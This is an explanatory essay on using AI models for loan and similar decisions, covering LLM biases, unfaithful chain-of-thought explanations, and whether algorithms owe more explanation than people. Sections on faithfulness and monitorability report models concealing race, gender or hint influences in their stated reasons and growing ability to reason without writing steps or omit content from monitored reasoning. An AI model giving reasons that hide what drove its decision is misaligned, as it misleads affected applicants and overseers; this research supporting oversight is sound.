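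Messages earlier in a conversation can also change a model's answer. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured nine biases in eight models, also from an older generation. They asked each question by itself, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message that showed a human bias. The neutral message increased the measured bias in seven of the eight models. In the smallest Llama model, the average rose from 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale that ends at 1. In the eighth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The biased messages usually had less effect than the neutral ones, perhaps because the models had learned to resist obvious bias. So a test that uses single questions may not predict how a model will behave during a long conversation with, for example, a loan officer.

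A loan officer who states an opinion could make a model's answers even less accurate. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each of their misleading exercises and presented it as the user's view, which cut the models' accuracy by 11 per cent. When they took both the wrong answer and the argument for it from another model, accuracy fell by 34 per cent, and every model was affected.

A bank could ask a language model about each applicant several times, changing the wording and the order of the options, and give the case to a person if the answers differ. Asking for several estimates in one reply is not a good substitute, because they are not independent. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking models to attach weights to their estimates increased their errors by 2 to 4 percentage points.

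### Errors in the opposite direction

Of Kraishan's six biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the human direction. The average score for framing was −0.34, meaning the models reacted to the difference between gains and losses, but in the opposite way to people. Scores were also negative in all seven models for confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a project because of what one has already invested. These three results could reflect quirks of the questions, since there were only five decisions per bias. Availability had no reliable effect.

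An auditor who checked whether framing affects these models the way it affects people would find that it doesn't, and might wrongly conclude that framing has no effect on them. Relevance requires a decision-maker to ignore the wording, so a model that overreacts against the wording fails this requirement just as a person swayed by it does.

Loss aversion may be an exception. The typical person would turn down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, because losses hurt more than equal gains please. A model that accepts the bet differs from people but makes 5 dollars on average. Kraishan suggests that the models may have learned to choose this way, in which case their negative score does not show an error. More broadly, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often work well for people. Anyone who wants to remove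 them from a model first has to decide which ones do harm.

Many recent models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If fast, intuitive thinking causes biases, more reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan compared models that reason with versions that do not, and set four limits on the length of the reasoning. The reasoning models were very slightly more biased on average, by 0.03, but that difference could easily be due to chance. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned longer.

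One model wrote about the same amount whatever the length limit, and two others often exceeded it. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on any question, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. It also tested only models from 2025. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering looked more promising and takes less computation. It reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though only slightly, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

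Writing out their steps did help nearly all the models on Avena and colleagues' misleading exercises. Those exercises have provable answers, so a model can catch a mistake by working through the calculation. Kraishan's management decisions can't be checked that way, and sentencing a shoplifter is more like those decisions than like the exercises.

### Names, prices and hiring

Language models can also treat people differently because of race or gender. The Bocconi researchers collected 25,000 responses in which Jev suggested an opening price for a car buyer. They changed only the buyer's name, using 125 names, except that for half the responses they also stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender. The only reliable difference between ethnic groups was $12.30 on a price of about $29,500, and it favoured Black buyers over white ones, whereas Black buyers did worse in the classic study of human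 car dealers.

This favorable result covers only one invented customer, a well-paid analyst in a wealthy part of Chicago. It is little evidence of how Jev would price a car for somebody poorer, or how another model would choose whom to interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models' hiring decisions varied with applicants' race and gender. The models' written reasoning did not mention this, so an applicant who read it would have found only acceptable reasons.

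### Testing whether a model's reasons are faithful

A feature attribution gives the loan applicant a list of numbers, whereas a language model can explain its decision in ordinary sentences. But the model produces those sentences the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the decision. Reasoning written before the answer can at least affect the answer, but it may still leave out something that mattered more.

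Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model to decide a set of cases and record its answers.
2. They add a cue that should not matter to each case, such as a note that a colleague would refuse the loan.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model changes its answer to match the cue.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Suppose the colleague's note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of them, a rate of 25 per cent. In the other 30, the model gives a different reason, perhaps that the applicant has not been in their job for long, although it approved the same applicant without the note. If the model's answers also vary by chance, the researchers have to repeat the questions to find out how many would have changed anyway.

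Kraishan summarises the two best-known experiments of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could write convincing reasoning for answers caused by a cue without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint only a minority of the time. Karvonen and Marks found the same pattern with race and gender as the cue.

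The test can show that a model left an influence out of its stated reasons, but it cannot prove that those reasons are faithful. A model might mention the colleague's note as a minor consideration when the note was the main reason for its answer. The test also covers only the cues that researchers think to plant.

Another test is to remove the reasons a model gives for rejecting somebody and see whether its decision changes, as it should if those were the real reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The researchers edited each rejected patient's record so that the stated obstacles no longer applied, then ran the model again. The decision changed in 27 per cent of cases for the worst system and 65 per cent for the best. Asking one system what would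 have to change raised its rate only from 49 to 58 per cent.

Another language model had made and checked the edits, and a doctor who reviewed a sample found about 80 per cent of them valid. Even a system with perfectly faithful reasons might therefore have scored only about 80 per cent, but all the systems scored well below that. Unfaithful reasons also leave patients without reliable recourse, because someone could meet every condition given in the explanation and still not qualify.

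An investigator who doubts the reasons a language model gives can still change the name on an application and run it again, as with a simpler model. They should repeat the test with different wordings of the application, since changing the name might affect the result in one version and not in another.

### When models stop needing to write

Language models used to be able to solve hard problems only by writing out the intermediate steps. That was a good reason to take their written reasoning seriously, because anyone who read the steps a model needed could see at least part of how it reached the answer.

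This reason is getting weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. One test measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

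In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that the better a model had learned to predict text, the better it could reason without writing out its steps. Some later stages of training also made models better at controlling what their written reasoning contained. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

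The argument that a model needs its written reasoning as scrap paper, and so reveals its real reasons there, was never very strong for most decisions that concern a loan applicant. A person can judge in seconds whether a missed payment outweighs a steady job, so a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning does not need to write it out for this judgment. The reasoning it gives may be an accurate record of how it decided or an explanation composed for the reader, and the applicant cannot tell which from the text.

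### What written reasoning can still show

A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is not faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading this reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, although it will miss some cases. They recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside other safeguards, and warn developers that changes in training could easily make this monitoring useless.

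A model would also have to be good at controlling its reasoning to hide things reliably. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's later tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out whatever researchers told them to omit, but still found it difficult to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following instructions, so the tests do not show how often models conceal things unprompted.

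Developers may be able to reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their reasoning retains as much information as possible about the final output. On three sets of tests, this made it easier for a second program to predict from the reasoning whether a model would behave safely. The second program was not used in training, so models should be less likely to learn to mislead it.

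A safety monitor has an easier job than the applicant, though, because it can compare thousands of cases and needs only one suspicious sentence to raise an alarm, while the applicant needs a complete account of what mattered in one case. If a model's reasoning mentioned race in one of every five decisions that race affected, a monitor would eventually detect the discrimination, but four out of five of the people affected would see no mention of race.

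In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's reasons are useful to an auditor even if the model made them up afterwards. They rely on Bovens's idea of accountability, in which a forum judges the account it receives without access to anyone's thoughts. When they trained three small models on examples of norm-breaking, the reasons the models gave shifted from safety towards self-interest. An auditor could use such a shift to trace a problem back to the training material.

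This is a sensible way to use many reasons together, but it would not help the applicant much, because reasons made up after a decision may justify a rule that played no part in it.

### Letting a program check the rules

To make stated reasons reliable, the clinical-trial researchers propose using the language model only to translate, not to make the decision. In their system, VERDICT, the model turns the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program called a solver works out whether the patient meets the requirements. The solver then searches for the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision, and the model puts the result into plain English.

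The toy bank could use the rule

approve if J = 1 and M = 0

The language model would read the application and record J = 1 and M = 1. The solver would refuse the loan and find that only M would have to change for approval. The bank could then tell the applicant that the missed payment was the reason. That explanation would be true of the rule and the recorded facts, because the solver used them to decide. Two applicants with the same recorded facts would also always get the same decision. Language models that decided directly were much less dependable. Even when the researchers gave them an explicit policy for handling missing information and applied it to each requirement in advance, the models' decisions matched the policy in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

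VERDICT was more accurate than every system the researchers compared it with, on two sets of cases and with several language models. A doctor who compared explanations without knowing which system had produced them preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons and a rival's in 3. That is one doctor's opinion, and the patient records were artificial and tidier than real ones.

The guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the language model misreads an application and records a missed payment that never happened, the solver will reach the wrong decision and give a logically valid reason for it. In one set of 363 cases, such misreadings caused 10 wrong decisions. Missing information was a bigger problem. VERDICT's answer differed from the official one in 59 cases, and in 31 of them it had filled a gap in the patient's record differently from the people who wrote the official answers.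 But VERDICT lists these assumptions, so a patient or doctor can see that it assumed, say, normal kidney function, and correct it.

This approach also needs somebody to write down the rules. Clinical trials and many welfare benefits already have written requirements. An employer choosing between two good candidates usually has no rule that a solver could apply. A language model could invent one, but the employer would then have to justify using it.

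## Should algorithms have to explain themselves more than people do?

An employer who chooses between two good candidates on a hunch has no rule to write down, but this rarely worries people as much as an opaque algorithm does. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. For example, a committee of the British House of Lords wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks. No judge or bank manager could meet this standard if it requires describing the process that produced the decision.

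Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain behaviour through physics, through design, or through beliefs and goals. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, we say that she is saving for a house, because a description of her neurons would be no use. Judges give the same kind of reasons for their decisions, and Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should too, for instance by showing which factors counted and how heavily. They support a right to explanation and object only to demands to inspect a model's inner workings. In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

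### Do people know why they decided?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right but said they had chosen it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the rejected one. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people missed most of the swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. These explanations were not significantly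 different from genuine ones in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

A sincere and detailed reason can therefore be false. But the experiment does not show that people never know their reasons, since someone could have known why they preferred the first face and still missed the swap. Judging strangers' faces is also quicker and less important than deciding on a loan.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions that are more like lending. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, as flats and films do, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to work out each person's method from their choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people described their method very well, and better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

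So not every human decision-maker is a black box. An applicant still can't tell whether a particular loan officer is one of the accurate ones. An officer who dislikes the applicant also has a motive to lie, which these studies did not test.

### Why experts seem easier to understand

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people worry less about human experts than about algorithms because they overestimate how well they understand the experts. They ran three experiments with about 400 Americans each, on parole decisions, video job interviews and medical scans. Each participant read about either an expert or an algorithm doing the task and rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the process. Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice gaps in their knowledge.

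| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Parole judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Recruiting algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt that they understood the judge much better than the parole algorithm, but most of that feeling disappeared once they tried to put their understanding into words. Their ratings of their own understanding fell by 2.13 points for the judge and by only 0.93 for the algorithm.

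Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the expert does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. When participants then had to explain how a judge does it, their ratings fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. When they had to explain how an algorithm does it, the falls in the two groups did not differ significantly. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion.

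These participants knew nothing about how the particular judge or algorithm worked, so the results may not apply to people who have received an explanation. The results also don't establish what standard to set. People who discover that they never understood judges could worry less about algorithms or more about judges. Bonezzi and colleagues lean towards worrying less about algorithms, and warn that strict transparency rules for "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" could harm society. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, replies that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, and that clear evidence of accuracy would do more to persuade sceptics.

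People don't always demand more of computers than of other people. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of faulty accounting software. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so they trusted it more than they would have trusted a human accuser.

### What would equal treatment require?

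Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects to the amount of disclosure that a right to explanation would involve. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. Knowing this may be enough for the applicant to plan what to do next, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, they also need to know why the history counts. It might show that somebody borrows responsibly, or it might just be a sign of wealth. Taylor points out that nobody ever questioned bank managers and actuaries this closely, so a right to such answers would mean overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else. She does not think this disruption defeats the right, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

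She also doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you. She would rather judge these systems by their outcomes. If a lending model consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it works. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect an individual's ability to plan. Judging by outcomes would also do little for our loan applicant if the bank had recorded a missed payment by mistake, because one wrong refusal hardly affects the statistics.

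Karlan and Kugelberg complain that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

Both objections depend on the usual treatment of human decisions being roughly acceptable. If it is not, we could remove the double standard by asking more of people. Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* supports this option, because a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm and the people subject to it need explanations just as much. American credit law already treats human and algorithmic decisions alike. This has not required an overhaul of banking, although the reasons that lenders have to give are much less substantial than the ones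 Taylor has in mind. Huang and Grote add that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce, which weakens the objection that explanations are too burdensome. But a counterfactual would show only that the borrowing history made the difference, not why the bank takes it into account.

The CITP Blog post *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that investigators can test an algorithm for bias more easily than they can question a person. It concludes that a process is usually opaque because somebody has chosen to keep it secret.

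One reader replied that a person's algorithm is only as accountable to others as that person is. Another remembered a biology professor who handed over her students' test and homework marks and asked for weights that would give certain students certain grades. She could have published the full formula, and any student could have used it to check their grade without learning how she had chosen the weights.

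### Reasons to ask more of a model

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms. One of their examples is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong angle to an automatic stability system, which pushed the plane's nose down. In the terms Zerilli and colleagues recommend, we could say that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too high. But to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can look for such a fault and redesign the system, but they can't redesign a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms do, and should make them as transparent as we reasonably can.

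They also argue that some models have no reasons of the ordinary kind to give. An image classifier might depend on a combination of pixel values such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

which doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason for seeing a dog. Software can suggest a more familiar reason, but we may be unable to check whether it is faithful.

The plane crash shows that investigators need access to the design, but not that passengers do, or that a loan applicant would benefit from a diagram of the bank's neural network. It's also unclear that we treat people so differently, since an investigator who suspected pilot error would look into the pilot's training and sleep. The point about pixels is harder to answer, but it is less troubling for a bank, whose inputs have ordinary meanings.

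In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that a model can be as transparent as a person but argues that this is not enough, because the processes that stay hidden are different. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we know roughly what to expect from the processes that people can't describe. Models are trained on many datasets for many goals, and they change quickly. Hill's most dramatic example is the fear that a powerful AI might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. A more ordinary worry is that models will discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways.

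Calling human judgement "uniform" overstates its consistency, since insurance underwriters priced the same case very differently. But Hill is right that the same explanation can be less reassuring when it comes from a machine. A person sorting messages into Christian and atheist would not rely on the word "Posting", as the model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested did, and we can rule that out without asking them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes the related point that we can often explain human decisions from the social norms and habits around them, even when the people who made them can't.

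Another common argument for holding algorithms to a stricter standard is that a faulty model can harm far more people than a faulty loan officer. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also have enormous effects, such as those of supreme court judges, and that high stakes justify a high standard for anybody. This is a good answer to the charge that their principle ignores scale, but it also means that a bank would have to examine its model more thoroughly than it examines any one of its officers.

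Another difference is that nobody can fine or dismiss a model. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we punish people to counteract bad motives, which machines lack. But the people who run a model can have bad motives, and they choose its target and cut-off. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, warn that software spreads responsibility so thinly that "the decision seems to be made by no one". To fix this, the bank would need to record who chose the data, who approved the model and who could have overruled it, rather than just explain the score better.

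People can also notice when a case does not fit the form. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that decided how much care disabled people would receive from the state. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The assessor could see what was wrong, but the form had no place for it and the software had no follow-up question. This is a real advantage of human judgement, but the many bail judges whose overrides were no better than random suggest that people overestimate it. It is mainly a reason to let somebody hear facts that the model lacks. Applicants would also need to know which facts the model has, so that they could tell what was missing.

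The most straightforward argument is that a bank can rerun a model at almost no cost, so it is reasonable to demand such tests even where the equivalent test of a person is impossible. Similarly, we expect a shop to keep receipts but not to remember every customer. This argument justifies testing models more than people, but not necessarily demanding longer explanations of their decisions.

### Can a reason bind a model?

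A human reason can be useful even when it poorly describes what caused the decision. If a loan officer says "I refused you because of a recent missed payment", the next applicant with a missed payment should expect a refusal too. If the officer approves that person, the first applicant can ask what the difference was, and colleagues may think less of an officer who has no answer. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. On their view, people who state their reasons are partly describing themselves and partly committing to behave as described.

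Later choice-blindness experiments give this some support. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those they had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended over the one they first preferred. In another experiment, participants rated political statements and then received false feedback that they had supported the opposite view. Many accepted the feedback and gave reasons for that view. Their opinions were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons. So a reason that was false when someone gave it can accurately explain their later choices.

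This is less comforting for the person who received the false reason. Suppose the officer refused the first applicant out of dislike and made up the part about the missed payment. Even if the officer then refuses everyone with a missed payment, the first refusal was still prejudiced, and later applicants are subject to a rule invented as an excuse. A duty to give reasons also doesn't guarantee consistency. The commitment works best when someone else can compare the stated reason with the officer's other decisions and object if they don't match.

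A post-hoc explanation does not constrain a model's later decisions. If software reports that a model refused somebody because of their age, when it actually used their ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until a person intervenes. Likewise, a language model's stated reason for refusing one applicant has no effect on the next application unless somebody builds the system to take it into account. People may still trust such reasons because they are used to hearing reasons from speakers who have to act consistently with them.

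The bank, on the other hand, could promise to approve everyone with a steady job and no recent missed payment. A regulator could then run the model on 100,000 past applications and look for exceptions, which would be easier than checking a loan officer's promise. The bank would have to agree to change the model or reverse the decision when a decision breaks the promise.

Only some explanations can work as promises about future decisions. If a lender says "We refuse everybody with a recent missed payment", the next applicant knows what to expect. Applicants can't work this out from a SHAP value of −12.5 for the missed payment, because many different rules could produce that value. This is a reason to prefer explanations in the form of rules, even though they often cover fewer cases.

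Whoever gives reasons for a decision also has to mean them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses referees in Nevada who hear appeals about unemployment benefits and can use generative AI to help write their decisions. It discusses whether officials may lawfully and morally let software make justification so easy, and whether they can delegate the duty to think. A referee who signs the text is still responsible for it. But writing out the reasons is one way to discover that the evidence does not support the decision, and a referee who only checks a fluent draft may never notice the problem.

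### Comparing institutions with institutions

Barocas and colleagues reject the comparison between a model and a human mind. People who decide on loans, jobs or university places usually can't decide as they please, because they work in bureaucracies with written rules, assigned responsibilities and procedures for challenging mistakes. These safeguards exist partly because individual judgement is unreliable. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who writes that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error".

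This means the psychological evidence counts against the conclusion that Zerilli and colleagues draw from it. If people often misreport their reasons, that is why a bank should keep records and hear appeals, and it does not excuse a bank that drops the appeals when it replaces its officers with a model. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor whose clients follow legal advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it. This is reasonable because the solicitor has professional duties and must be ready to justify the advice if asked.

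Barocas and colleagues' comparison also depends on what has been automated. When programmers turn an agency's written policy into software, officials have already debated the rules, and the main danger is that the code departs from them. Programmers may also settle an ambiguous point themselves, and so make policy without the authority to do so. When a model's rules come from past data, officials may never have debated them. An official who applied an unwritten rule of thumb might at least have had to defend it to a colleague.

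Real institutions often fall short of this ideal, as Zerilli and colleagues rightly point out. Appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Committees require their members to justify themselves, but people can accept an empty justification, as they did in the photocopier study. A bank with secretive officers and no appeals could easily treat people worse than a bank with an opaque model, good records and a manager with the time and power to reverse the model's decisions. We therefore have to compare the procedures that applicants would actually face.

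The European rights to an explanation of credit decisions apply only when automated processing is involved, so an applicant whom a loan officer refuses on a hunch cannot use them. A bank could therefore avoid explaining its refusals by going back to hunches. The American rule prevents this because it covers every refusal.
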